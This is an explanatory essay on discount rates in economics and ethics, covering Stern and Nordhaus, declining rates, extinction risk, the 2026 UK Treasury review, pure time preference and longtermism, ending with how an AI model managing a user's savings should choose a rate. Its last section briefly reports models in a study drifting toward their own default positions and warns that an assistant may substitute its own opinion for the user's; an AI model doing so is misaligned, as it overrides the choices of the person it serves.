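Stern: 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4 percent

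Nordhaus: 1.5 + 2 × 2 = 5.5 percent

Preventing a million dollars of damage a century from now is worth up to 249,000 dollars today at Stern's rate, but only about 4,700 dollars at Nordhaus's.

Most of the 4.1-percentage-point gap between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates arises because Nordhaus expected faster growth and gave less weight to a dollar that goes to richer people. Pure time preference, which people often describe as the source of the disagreement, accounts for only 1.4 points. If Nordhaus had adopted Stern's 0.1 percent for pure time preference and changed nothing else, the million dollars would have been worth about $18,000 today. If Stern had adopted Nordhaus's 1.5 percent, it would have been worth about $63,000.

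Stern and Nordhaus also chose their numbers in different ways. Stern thought pure time preference ethically indefensible, so his 0.1 percent represents only the yearly chance that humanity dies out. Nordhaus chose ρ and η so that the resulting discount rate matched the return people earn on capital. He reasoned that if other investments return 5.5 percent, a society that puts its money into climate protection returning 1.4 percent leaves its descendants poorer than they could have been.

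Nordhaus's argument is sound if someone invests the money for a century and passes the proceeds to the people whom climate change harms. It is weaker if nobody does this, or if money cannot repair the harm. The return on capital also includes a reward for bearing risk. Freeman and Groom report that inflation-protected British government bonds, which carry very little risk, were paying around 2 percent in June 2026. An economist who takes the rate from the market therefore still has to decide which return to use.

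### Uncertainty about the rate

In 1998 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that a government unsure which discount rate is right should average the weights that the possible rates give to a future benefit, not the rates themselves. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 7 percent, compounded continuously.

| Delay | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Effective yearly rate |
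|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.905 | 0.497 | 0.701 | 3.6% |
| 50 years | 0.607 | 0.030 | 0.318 | 2.3% |
| 100 years | 0.368 | 0.001 | 0.184 | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 0.007 | almost 0 | 0.003 | 1.1% |

The effective rate falls because the 7 percent case contributes less and less to the average, and after a century nearly all of the average comes from the 1 percent case. By this method, a million dollars of damage in 100 years is worth about 184,000 dollars today, compared with about 18,000 when discounted at the average rate of 4 percent.

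The French economist Christian Gollier found that the same uncertainty can also seem to make the effective rate rise with the delay. A dollar invested for a century grows to 2.72 dollars at 1 percent and to 1,097 dollars at 7 percent. The average is 550 dollars, which corresponds to a rate of 6.3 percent. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the conflict in 2010. If capital earns 7 percent, people a century from now will be very rich, and another dollar will do them very little good. Once the calculation allows for this, the two methods agree and the effective rate falls with the delay.

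The argument also requires the uncertainty to last. If the rate were 1 percent in some years and 7 percent in others, the high and low years would roughly cancel out and the effective rate would stay near 4 percent at every horizon. Freeman and Groom examined British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that its ordinary fluctuations were too small and too brief to justify much of a decline in the rate. They found a stronger justification in the possibility that the economy has entered, or will enter, a long period of slow growth. They estimate that this possibility should lower the rate by 0.75 percentage points over a century, far less than in Weitzman's example.

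A government that keeps applying the same declining rates can reverse its own decisions, as a hyperbolic discounter does. Freeman and Groom recommend 3 percent for the first 30 years and 2.5 percent for the next 45. Suppose a ministry could spend 100 million pounds on a project in 2060 and get back 102.75 million in 2061. In 2026, both dates are more than 30 years away, so the ministry discounts the year between them at 2.5 percent and approves the project. If it applies the same rates again in 2060, it discounts that year at 3 percent and rejects the project.

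The ministry has a good reason to change its mind if it has learned by 2060 that growth was strong, but not if it is merely reusing an old table. It therefore helps that Freeman and Groom also recommend reviewing the rate at least every five years, with a focus on growth.

### Extinction and lesser disasters

A benefit a century from now counts only if someone is alive to receive it. If humanity has a constant chance h of dying out each year, its probability of surviving t years is e^(−ht). Multiplying future benefits by this probability is equivalent to discounting them exponentially at the rate h. Humanity has about a 90 percent chance of surviving the next century at Stern's extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, but a 37 percent chance if the risk is 1 percent a year.

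Discounting for extinction risk reduces the expected value of a future benefit because the benefit may never arrive. Suppose a programme would save 1,000 people in 2126, and there is a 10 percent chance that nobody will be alive then. The expected number of people saved is 900, but each of them matters as much as anyone alive today. An analyst who has already reduced the forecast benefits to allow for extinction should not also include that risk in the discount rate.

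A disaster that leaves survivors has the opposite effect. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that people in 2126 will have half the forecast consumption. With η at 1.25, a pound would then do them 2.4 times as much good as on the forecast path. Because of that chance, a pound that is certain to arrive is worth about 14 percent more in expectation than if the disaster were impossible. For this reason Freeman and Groom subtract 0.5 percentage points from the Ramsey rate to allow for rare disasters. "Catastrophic risk" can therefore raise the discount rate if the catastrophe would kill the people who would have benefited, or lower it if the catastrophe would make them poorer.

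Official guidance has not always separated these. HM Treasury's *Discounting*, published in February 2026, added 1 percentage point for catastrophic risk. If all of that had been extinction risk, it would have implied a 63 percent chance that humanity dies out within a century. Instead, it covered milder risks, such as disruption from natural disasters, plus a small allowance for the tendency of public projects to bring the largest benefits when the economy is doing well. Freeman and Groom recommend keeping the 1 point but justifying it only by this tendency. For example, a new railway is busiest in a boom, when people least need the extra benefit, which justifies a somewhat higher discount rate.

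### "The Paradox of Doom"

If extinction risk is a reason to discount the future, a higher risk seems to justify discounting it more. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that this response makes the risk harder to reduce. People who come to believe extinction is more likely become more impatient and invest less in long-term projects, including those that would prevent extinction, so the risk grows. The paper applies this argument to climate change, pandemics and advanced AI.

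Their model separates the risk that one person dies from the risk that everyone does. Suppose a person has a 1 percent chance of dying each year and humanity has a 0.1 percent chance of dying out. Someone who cares only about herself discounts at about 1.1 percent a year, because either event would end her consumption. Someone who cares equally about her descendants discounts at only 0.1 percent if a birth replaces every death, because her descendants will consume what she does not live to use. A terminal diagnosis would sharply raise the selfish person's rate and leave the other's unchanged. News that the extinction risk had risen to 0.5 percent would raise both rates by 0.4 points, because extinction would leave no descendants to benefit.

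This part of the argument is convincing. The paradox is less secure, because the model takes the extinction risk as given and doesn't include a decision about whether to reduce it. Growiec and Prettner instead infer the weaker incentive to reduce it from the higher discount rate. They also make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk. That exception covers most of the cases that matter, since hardly anyone would pay for prevention they thought useless.

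Suppose each year of human survival is equally valuable, the yearly extinction risk h stays constant unless someone reduces it, and society discounts at 0.5 percent a year for other reasons. The whole expected future is then worth 1/(h + 0.005) years like the present one, or 100 years if the risk is 0.5 percent. The table shows what several investments are worth at different levels of risk. Its last three columns are in days or years of human survival.

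| Yearly extinction risk | Weight of an ordinary benefit due in a century | Cutting this year's risk by a tenth | Cutting this year's risk by 0.01 points | Halving the risk permanently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | nothing | not possible | nothing |
| 0.1% | 0.55 | 6 days | 6 days | 15 years |
| 0.5% | 0.37 | 18 days | 4 days | 33 years |
| 1% | 0.22 | 24 days | 2 days | 33 years |
| 5% | 0.004 | 33 days | less than a day | 15 years |

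Growiec and Prettner are right that a higher extinction risk weakens the case for ordinary investments, such as a sea wall, and for a measure that removes a fixed number of percentage points from this year's risk. Such a measure is worth less when the risk is higher because the future it protects is less likely to last. But a measure that removes a fixed share of this year's risk becomes more valuable as the risk grows. The value of permanently halving the risk rises until the risk reaches about 0.7 percent a year, and then falls.

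The first row contains the strongest objection to the paradox. Growiec and Prettner say that governments currently act as if the risk of extinction were close to zero. A government that believes this has no reason to spend money on prevention, so acknowledging the risk can at first only strengthen its incentive to do so. That incentive weakens only if the government comes to believe that the risk is high and will stay high, and then only for some measures.

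The case for prevention is even stronger if the danger is temporary, because prevention then protects a long and fairly safe future. Suppose the risk is 5 percent a year for ten years and 0.1 percent a year after that. Cutting this year's risk by a tenth is then worth about 200 days, compared with 33 days if the risk stays at 5 percent permanently.

Freeman and Groom's practical recommendation also conflicts with the paradox. They recommend a discount rate of 1.5 percent instead of 3 percent for the first 30 years for projects that help mainly when society is in serious trouble, such as preparing for pandemics or preventing the largest terrorist attacks. People would survive these disasters, so the lower rate doesn't directly settle how to value preventing extinction. But it shows that a greater fear of disaster can be a reason to discount protective measures less.

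### What experts recommend

In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje surveyed more than 200 experts on social discounting. The median recommended discount rate for risk-free benefits was 2 percent a year, and more than three-quarters found that rate acceptable. The median value for pure time preference was 0.5 percent, but the most common answer was zero.

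Stern's 1.4 percent is much closer to this median than Nordhaus's 5.5 percent. The comparison is a little unfair to Nordhaus, because he was matching the return on risky capital and the survey asked about a risk-free rate. Most of the experts recommended a rate different from the one the Ramsey rule gives with their own values for ρ, η and g, so they evidently treat the rule as one consideration among several.

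Freeman and Groom, who co-wrote that survey, ran another for the 2026 review. Respondents strongly favoured rates that decline with the delay, and many expected consumption growth to slow from 1.5 to 1 percent a year over the next century. They also thought the Treasury's η of 1 was too low. Both surveys point to a risk-free rate of about 2 percent, though they are not fully independent.

The review shows how such a number comes about in practice. Freeman and Groom's version of the Ramsey rule gives

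0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.875 percent

where the last term is the adjustment for rare disasters. They round this to 2 percent after comparing it with bond yields, the survey and the practice of other governments, then add 1 percent for the risk of an average public project. The theory narrows the range considerably, but the final figure of 3 percent rests on judgment.

### Official rates in 2026

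The United States has recently changed its discount rates twice. In 2003 the White House budget office told agencies to use both 3 and 7 percent when weighing the costs and benefits of regulation, in guidance called Circular A-4. The lower rate reflected the return on government bonds, and the higher one the pre-tax return on private capital. A revision in November 2023 replaced both with 2 percent, and lower rates for the distant future. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to withdraw the revision and restore the 2003 version. Damage of $1 million a century from now is worth about $138,000 today at 2 percent, $52,000 at 3 percent and $1,150 at 7 percent. Growth forecasts changed far too little in those 14 months to explain the changes in rates.

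The Green Book, the British Treasury's manual for judging public projects, has used declining discount rates since 2003. The government has lowered the main rate from 3.5 to 3 percent, a change it confirmed in its October 2026 budget. It accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. The next table compares the February guidance with the review's recommended rates and gives the present value, under each schedule, of a benefit of 1 million pounds due in 100 years.

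| Schedule | Years 0–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 | Present value of £1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026, standard | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | £51,000 |
| February 2026, health and life | 1.5% | 1.29% | 1.07% | £276,000 |
| Review, standard | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.25% | £78,000 |
| Review, protection against disasters | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.75% | £339,000 |

Each rate applies only to the years in its own column, so a benefit in year 100 is discounted using all three. For benefits more than 125 years away, Freeman and Groom recommend that analysts estimate the effects on welfare directly instead of using a fixed schedule, because a small error in the rate compounds into a huge one over such periods.

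The row for health and life is the closest thing to an official discount rate for lives. HM Treasury leaves out the growth term because people don't value an extra year of life less when their incomes rise. The remaining rate consists of 0.5 percent for pure time preference and 1 percent for catastrophic risk. On this schedule, one life now counts as much as 3.6 lives in a century, compared with 44 for the median household in Cropper and colleagues' surveys.

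Most of that remaining rate came from the risk term. Freeman and Groom propose that the 1 percent reflects the tendency of projects to do best in a boom. If so, there is less reason to apply it to lives, since the number of people a hospital saves hardly depends on the state of the economy.

Freeman and Groom recommend dropping the separate discount rate for health. Analysts would instead convert health benefits into money, let the value of health rise over time, and discount the result at the standard rate. Under the old rates, this changes almost nothing if the value of health rises by 2 percent a year. Under the rates they recommend, one life now would count as much as 1.8 lives a century from now if that value rose by 2 percent a year, and 2.9 if it rose by 1.5 percent. The weight on future lives would then depend on a forecast of what people will pay for health, and few readers of a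 government appraisal would notice this.

The February guidance also told analysts to repeat the calculation without pure time preference for any project lasting more than 50 years. It cited Stern's view that this term is not ethically defensible where a project irreversibly takes a great deal from future people. Removing the term raises the present value of the 1 million pounds from 51,000 to 77,000 pounds. Freeman and Groom advise against this second calculation because they want the Treasury to commit to a single rate. They would keep the 0.5 percent and also publish the undiscounted annual benefits, so that ministers can discuss fairness between generations separately.

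## Whether well-being should count for less because it comes later

Growth, uncertainty and the chance of extinction can all justify discounting later benefits without treating later people as less important. Pure time preference, which discounts well-being merely because it comes later, needs a different defence. Suppose a government can save either one person this year or two people in 2526. Both rescues are certain to work, and everyone saved would live an equally good life. Most philosophers who have written about this say the government may not save the one person merely because she lives sooner, while economists disagree.

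### The case for a zero rate

The traditional argument against discounting later well-being is that, from an impartial point of view, the date at which people live cannot affect the value of their happiness. Henry Sidgwick made this argument in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination.

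Nordhaus accused Stern of taking this view from British utilitarianism, the tradition that judges acts by how much well-being they produce. But Mogensen points out in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?* (his δ is the rate written here as ρ) that not everyone who holds the view is a utilitarian. John Rawls, a leading critic of utilitarianism, also saw no grounds for pure time preference. The political philosopher Simon Caney, another critic, argues that living later does not make people less deserving or their needs less pressing.

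In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Derek Parfit asked how much weight we should give to remote effects of our choices, such as accidental deaths from escaped radiation. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared time with space. He observed that distance in space often goes along with things that matter morally, such as how well we can predict our effects on people, yet nobody proposes to discount deaths by a certain percentage per yard.

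Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen extended this case in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They examined the usual reasons for discounting, including uncertainty, growing wealth and special ties to family, and argued that each should be weighed directly, because time is only a rough proxy for them. If we know that a container of nuclear waste will leak in 300 years, the fact that most 300-year forecasts are unreliable is no reason to care less about the people the leak will poison.

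Over such periods, even a low discount rate makes later deaths count for far less. The table shows how many later deaths would equal one death today, with the rate compounded annually.

| Rate of pure time preference | In 100 years | In 500 years | In 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.6 | 12 | 147 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 145 | 21,000 |
| 1.5% (Nordhaus) | 4.4 | 1,710 | 2.9 million |

An official in 1526 who discounted future well-being at 1 percent a year would have given one of her contemporaries more weight than 144 people alive in 2026 combined. It is hard to see what about us could have justified that.

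### The burden on the present

The main objection from economists is that a zero rate asks too much of people alive today. Ramsey noticed the difficulty himself. His rule for how much a nation should save is

saving × marginal utility of consumption = bliss − present utility

Marginal utility is the well-being that one more pound of spending would add, and "bliss" is the highest level of well-being that wealth could bring. Ramsey illustrated the rule with a family that earns 500 pounds a year. On his invented scale, bliss is 8, spending 200 pounds gives a utility of 3, and spending one more pound would add 1/60. Saving the other 300 pounds satisfies the rule, because 300 × 1/60 = 8 − 3. Under the rule, the family should save 60 percent of its income, which Ramsey admitted was more than anyone would normally suggest.

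In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, Kenneth Arrow (1995) based his case for discounting mainly on how much people would have to save without it. In his model, capital produces everything and earns a fixed return α. Without pure time preference, the Ramsey rule becomes α = ηg, so consumption should grow at the rate α/η. Capital has to grow equally fast, which requires saving a share 1/η of income, or two-thirds if η is 1.5. Arrow called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". He concluded that the rate of pure time preference must be positive, and very tentatively suggested 1 percent a year.

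But even in Arrow's model, his rate of 1 percent does little to reduce the saving required. With a rate of pure time preference ρ, the share of income saved becomes (1 − ρ/α)/η. If capital earns 5 percent, Arrow's rate lowers saving only from 67 to 53 percent of income. Lowering it to 25 percent would require a rate of just over 3 percent, and at 3 percent one death today counts as much as about 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now.

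The required saving rate is so high mostly because of the assumption that capital produces everything. In a standard growth model, labour and steadily improving technology also contribute. A country without pure time preference should then save a/η of its income in the long run, where a is the share of income that goes to capital owners. If that share is a third and capital never wears out, the country should save 22 percent, which is demanding but not incredible.

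Parfit's reply in *Reasons and Persons* does not depend on the model. If we think that no generation has to sacrifice more than a certain amount for later ones, we should say so directly. Such a limit is about how much people owe, and later lives can still matter just as much. A discount rate is a poor way to express this limit, because it could excuse a generation from preventing a distant catastrophe even when prevention would require very little sacrifice.

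Arrow came close to this position in the same lecture. He accepted that morality calls for equal treatment of all generations but denied that people must always comply in full. He suggested that each generation gives extra weight to its own well-being and treats all later generations alike. This is beta-delta discounting with δ at 1 and a generation as the period. The weights are 1, β, β, β, …, so a life in 2526 counts as much as one in 2126.

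No generation controls what its successors will save, so each has to guess how later generations will use what it leaves them. Arrow relies on Phelps and Pollak's analysis of this situation, in which generations end up saving roughly as if they all discounted at a constant rate. That may help predict what societies do, but it isn't a reason to care less about well-being in 2526 than in 2126.

### Partiality towards nearer generations

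A mother can care more about her own child than about a stranger without thinking the stranger's life is worth less. Philosophers call reasons like hers agent-relative, because they depend on who is choosing. Stern thought the appeal to such reasons was the only ethical argument for pure time preference with "some traction".

Mogensen develops the argument under the name "discounting for kinship". The next generation consists of our children, nieces and nephews, the one after that consists of our grandchildren and their cousins, and the ties weaken with each step. The discount depends on kinship, and the date is only a rough measure of it. Mogensen finds it hard to believe Parfit's objection that special ties make no difference to how wrong it is to inflict grave harm. Many people think it permissible to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one stranger, but would hesitate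 to say so if that person were the chooser's own child.

Mogensen accepts Parfit's point that kinship cannot justify a constant discount rate. Family ties add to the concern we owe everyone, so as they fade, our concern for a descendant should fall to the level we owe a stranger and no lower. At 1.5 percent a year, one person today counts as much as 1,710 descendants in 500 years. Anyone who accepts that weighting should also be willing to put one member of her own group ahead of 1,709 strangers alive now. Mogensen thinks this favors one's own group too much, and suggests that the weight on each future person should never drop below about 1/500. A large enough future population could still outweigh the present, so his view does not remove Arrow's worry about excessive sacrifice.

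Kinship also gives a Norwegian no reason to favor Bangladeshis alive today over those alive in 2126, since all of them are strangers to her. Mogensen replies that climate policy is a decision for everyone now alive, acting together, and that all future people will descend from someone in that group. He thinks a group can have reasons that its members lack. Suppose two mothers can save two drowning people only by working together. They should save their two children rather than one child and a stranger, although neither mother alone has any reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger.

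This is the weakest step in the argument. The mothers' joint reason comes from what each owes her own child, whereas Mogensen leaves open how individual people's reasons would combine into reasons for humanity as a whole. If kinship is biological, adding up everyone's ties removes the discount. A child gets half of her ancestry from each of two parents and a quarter from each of four grandparents, so her ties to any earlier generation add up to one. Mogensen also allows for social ties, but those fade within a few generations, which gives us no reason to prefer the people of 2300 to the people of 2500. He also thinks that morality permits much more partiality than it requires, so a government that chose to weigh future people almost equally would do nothing wrong.

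### Robust Temporalism

A bolder defence holds that time itself matters. In *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, Lloyd (2021) describes a woman trapped in a military bunker who can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill the 5,000 people of Town One in five days, and the other will kill the 6,000 people of Town Two in 70 years. Many people he has asked think she should save Town One. Lloyd calls the view behind this answer Robust Temporalism. It holds that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives, and that we should therefore sometimes save the smaller number.

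Informal answers to one story are weak evidence, especially as people may suspect that somebody will find another way to stop the second missile within 70 years. The answers also support only a low discount rate, since 0.3 percent a year is enough to make the 5,000 outweigh the 6,000. But Lloyd has a good reply to Ramsey's charge of weak imagination. Although people tend to picture their own distant future less vividly, the residents of both towns are strangers, and we can stipulate that life in the two towns is much the same, so weak imagination does not obviously explain the preference for Town One.

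Lloyd explains the preference by comparing nearness in time with friendship or shared nationality. At any moment, a person can influence only the future events that a signal travelling at the speed of light could reach, which Lloyd calls that person's region of moral concern. The woman's region is almost identical to that of Town One's residents five days later. In seventy years, many of the events she can influence now will be in the past, so she shares fewer possible responsibilities with Town Two's residents. Lloyd thinks that sharing such responsibilities could create a special obligation.

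The idea avoids discounting by place, because any two people she could save at the same date share equally large parts of her region. But it is hard to see why strangers should owe each other more just because they could in principle influence the same events. Unlike friends, they need not know each other or do things together. Lloyd offers no general account of which relationships create obligations and has not yet found a definition of the degree of overlap. His argument also excludes anyone who cannot have moral duties, such as animals and presumably babies, so a baby in Town One would have no stronger claim than a baby in Town Two.

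Lloyd rejects constant discounting, because at any constant rate there is a date beyond which saving one person today outweighs saving a billion. At 1 percent a year, it is about 2,080 years away. He argues that the weight on later lives should instead level off above zero, at a floor that represents the duty we owe to anyone at any time. One function with this shape, chosen only for illustration, is

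weight = 0.2 + 0.8e^(−0.02t)

where 0.2 is the floor and t is the delay in years. Suppose a government can save 100 people in 2126 or 130 people in 2151. In 2026 the weights are 0.31 and 0.27, and the 130 people win by 34.5 to 30.8. By 2126 the weights are 1 and 0.69, and the 100 people win by 100 to 89. The government has reversed its decision without learning anything new.

Ramsey had already noted that successive generations would disagree in this way unless the discount rate were constant. The philosopher John Broome considers such incoherence irrational in policymaking.

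Lloyd replies that special obligations often change in this way. He imagines a perfectly moral man who sets up a charitable foundation to support a museum of his wife's archaeological finds. The man knows she will die in a few decades and he will then marry a cancer researcher, whose work he will have strong reasons to fund. For now, he has some reason to write a charter he cannot alter later. Mogensen adds that we can demand consistency from one person, but successive generations are different people with different loyalties.

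These replies show that moral reasons can change over time without anyone being confused. But the comparison with marriage is imperfect, because the man's obligations change when he marries someone new, while the government's change only because time has passed. Robust Temporalism also has an awkward practical result. Each generation would have a moral reason to restrict what the next can do, and the next would have a moral reason to undo those restrictions.

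### People's actual preferences

Some economists would rather not set the discount rate by moral argument. *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) distinguishes two dominant approaches to public discount rates, one based on market prices and the other on ethics. Defenders of the market approach can argue that a democratic government acts for its citizens, whose saving and borrowing show how much they care about the future. On this view, an official who imposed a zero rate would be replacing the citizens' values with her own.

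The case for discounting is most persuasive when the costs and benefits fall within one life. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) compares impatience with supporting the Knicks, a New York basketball team. A fan may have no rational basis for caring more about the team's results in 2022 than in 2030, but she also has none for caring about the team at all. Someone who thinks we should satisfy people's preferences cannot dismiss either preference. The blog post argues that this defence does not work across generations, because they consist of different people. A person's wish to have her own pleasures sooner is no reason to count someone else's for less.

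Citizens can also have opinions about future generations and vote accordingly. Cowen and Parfit reply that voters' opinions bear on what a government may do against their wishes, but do not settle what voters ought to want. A voter who wonders how much future people matter cannot find out from an opinion poll. Future people, who have the most at stake, also cannot vote or buy anything in today's markets.

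### An endless future

Equal treatment runs into a mathematical problem if the future never ends. We can write a possible future as an endless list of numbers, one for the well-being of each generation. A ranking of such lists might reasonably satisfy four conditions:

- Completeness: it compares every pair of lists.
- Sensitivity: if one list is at least as good for every generation and better for some generation, it is better overall.
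- Equal treatment: swapping the well-being of two generations leaves a list exactly as good as before.
- Continuity: lists that are very close to each other cannot be far apart in the ranking.

In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond showed that no ranking can satisfy all four conditions. In one version of the proof, sensitivity makes (1, 0, 0, 0, …) better than a list of zeros. By equal treatment, every other list with a single 1 is just as good as (1, 0, 0, 0, …), however late the 1 comes. As the 1 moves later, these lists match the list of zeros for longer. If continuity means that lists which match for long enough must be close in rank, the list of zeros has to be at least as good as (1, 0, 0, 0, …), which contradicts sensitivity. Exponential discounting avoids the contradiction by giving up equal treatment, since the 1 then adds less value the later it comes.

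Tjalling Koopmans had already derived impatience in 1960 without mentioning equal treatment. He assumed continuity, sensitivity, that we can rank what happens from the second period onwards without considering the first, and that this ranking stays the same if everything moves one period later. Arrow considered the result a "crushing answer" to the moral case for a zero rate. He imagined an investment that only the first generation can make and that gives every later generation a small benefit. Any sacrifice by the first generation is a finite loss, while the benefits add up to an infinite gain, so without discounting, that generation should always give up more as long as it has anything left.

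The theorem is less damaging than Arrow suggests. The short proof uses a version of continuity that assumes events hardly matter if they come late enough, which is close to assuming impatience. Diamond's conflict remains if lists count as close only when they are close for every generation, and that version is harder to dismiss. But the theorem does not show which condition to give up, and it supports no particular rate. A discount rate of a billionth of a percent a year would satisfy the other three conditions as well as 1 percent would.

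Someone committed to equal treatment can give up completeness, the requirement that any two futures can be ranked. One well-known rule ranks a future higher if its running total of well-being eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. It cannot compare (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, …) with (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …), because the running totals are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5 and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, and the lead keeps changing. Ramsey avoided infinite totals by adding up how far each moment fell short of bliss, a sum that can be finite even over an endless future. In practice the problem may not arise, because a constant yearly chance of extinction makes the expected total finite without any pure time preference.

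### Longtermism

If later lives count in full, their number matters a great deal. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue for longtermism on this basis. In a 2019 paper that Lloyd quotes, they suggest there is at least a 1 percent chance that civilisation lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in about a billion years. With ten billion people a century, this implies an expected 10^15 future people, or 100,000 for each person alive today. Even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could then do more good than anything we can do for people now.

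A 1 percent annual rate of pure time preference would defeat this argument. Ten billion people a century is 100 million a year, and even if that continued forever, all of them together would count for only as much as 100 million/0.01, or ten billion, people today. A discount function with a floor weakens the argument much less. If the floor is Mogensen's 1/500, the 10^15 future people still count for at least as much as two trillion people today.

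Lloyd argues that a floor on the weight given to future lives could still change what a donor should do. He compares spending 3,500 dollars on malaria prevention, which saves one life, with spending it on reducing the risk of extinction from biotechnology. On the estimate most favourable to reducing extinction risk, each extra year of life costs ten cents, so the money adds 500 lives of 70 years in expectation. Malaria prevention is then the better choice if the floor is somewhat below 1/500. The cost estimate matters at least as much as the floor, because it ranges from ten cents to 100 dollars. At 100 dollars a year, the money adds only half a life, and malaria prevention is the better choice even without discounting.

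One can also reject longtermism while giving later lives full weight, because the argument for longtermism usually also assumes that the value of a world is the sum of the value of the lives in it. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, consider ten billion people with a welfare level of 1. We could raise them all to 2, or create n new people at 1.5. If we care about total welfare, creating people is better once n exceeds about 6.7 billion. If we care about average welfare, helping the existing people is always better, because it raises the average to 2, while adding people at 1.5 leaves it below 1.5.

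Tarsney and Thomas then show that averaging is a less reliable way to keep the number of new people from mattering than it seems. The average has to include everyone the choice does not affect, including all the people and animals that have ever lived. Suppose this background population is enormous and has an average welfare of 0.5. Creating one person with a welfare of 1.5 then raises the overall average about as much as raising one existing person's welfare by one point, so the number of new people still matters.

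Long-term effects are also hard to predict, a problem Christian Tarsney examines in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). Later events tend to wipe out the difference an act makes. If the chance of this is 0.1 percent a year, the act has a 37 percent chance of still making a difference after 1,000 years, but only about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000 years. Like extinction risk, this acts like an exponential discount rate without making anyone's life less valuable. Tarsney does not reject longtermism, because preventing extinction has unusually lasting effects and the future population could be vast if people settle other star systems. But the case for longtermism may then depend on very small probabilities of enormous benefits.

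David Thorstad objects that surviving one danger leaves humanity exposed to the next. Suppose the chance of extinction is r in every century, and each century that humanity survives has a value of v. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by fr, so the gain is

fr × v/r = fv

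The value of reducing this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving it is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 1 percent or 20 percent, and removing it completely is worth one century. With ten billion people a century, removing it is worth ten billion lives, which is an enormous benefit but far less than 10^15 lives.

Longtermists often reply that today's danger is temporary, which makes prevention worth more. But for prevention to be worth much more, the risk would have to fall very far and stay low. If the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.01 percent in each later century, cutting this century's risk to 18 percent is worth about 200 centuries. If the later risk is 1 percent per century, the same cut is worth about two centuries.

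## Which discounting an aligned system should use

An aligned system acts as the people responsible for it intend, and the people with the right to decide how much a delay matters differ from one task to another. The same model might help an employee decide whether to save, divide a repair fund among neighbours, and advise a ministry on flood defences. Deciding how much a life in 2526 should count would not settle which discount rate the model should use, because most of its work has nothing to do with 2526.

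### Acting for one user

Suppose an employer will pay 125 dollars in a year for every 100 dollars that an employee puts into a savings scheme today. The employee has asked an AI assistant to manage her pay. She discounts at 3 percent a year, and her present bias (β = 0.7) takes another 30 percent off the value of anything she can't have now. The 125 dollars is therefore worth about 85 dollars to her today, so she would rather spend the 100. When the assistant asks about next year's pay, the present bias reduces the value of both options equally, and she prefers to save.

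| Rate the assistant could use | Per year | Sum in a year equal to $100 now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her stated rate today | 47% | $147 | spend |
| Her rate between later dates | 3% | $103 | save |
| Market rate, savings account | 4% | $104 | save |
| Market rate, unpaid credit card | 30% | $130 | pay off the card |

The market rate shows which option leaves her with more money. Anyone can check it, and using it requires no judgment of her character. But it has to be the rate she faces. If she owes on a credit card at 30 percent, paying off 100 dollars now means she owes 130 dollars less in a year, which beats the scheme. She also can't learn from an interest rate whether she would enjoy a long holiday more at thirty or at sixty.

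Following her stated rate respects her choice, and she may know things that the assistant does not, such as that her rent is due. But the assistant always asks her when her present bias is strongest. Every year she would plan to join the scheme the next year, then put it off again. If she meant to save 2,000 dollars a year, she would lose 500 dollars each time by not following her own plan.

The rate she would endorse on reflection is the one she would stand by after seeing both of her answers side by side. It is more attractive than a rate an adviser might impose because it is still her own. But nobody can observe it, and an assistant that estimates it may substitute its own opinion, much as the models that voted as trustees in Fulay and colleagues' study drifted towards their own default positions. Her answer about next year is not necessarily the considered one. People planning a year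 ahead can underestimate how much they will need the money, and someone who drops her plan after a dentist's bill has learned something new. Asking her what has changed is safer than guessing.

For most of the conversation, the assistant can respect her choice and care for her long-term interests by doing the same things. It can point out the 25 percent return, remind her of last year's plan and offer to enrol her from next January, with the option to cancel. The two aims conflict only if she understands all this and still wants the 100 dollars now.

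Anthropic and OpenAI both defer to the user's choice. In *Claude's Constitution*, the 2026 document that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to weigh a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. They warn that technology can easily serve people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment, and they accept reliance on Claude that the person "would endorse on reflection". But they also ask Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Claude can express concern about a risky personal venture, but the decision remains the person's.

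OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the corresponding document for ChatGPT, asks models to consider a user's long-term goals but forbids them to pursue goals that the user has neither stated nor logically implied. A model may politely push back when a request seems to conflict with the user's best interests, but it must then respect the user's final decision. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to these rules in two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026, which mostly concern teenagers and false premises.

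These passages give no discount rate, but OpenAI tells its models to assume, unless they have other evidence, that a user has the preferences of "an average, reasonable human being". An average discount rate may not be a reasonable one. The average person in economic experiments discounts money at about 33 percent a year, which few financial advisers would call reasonable.

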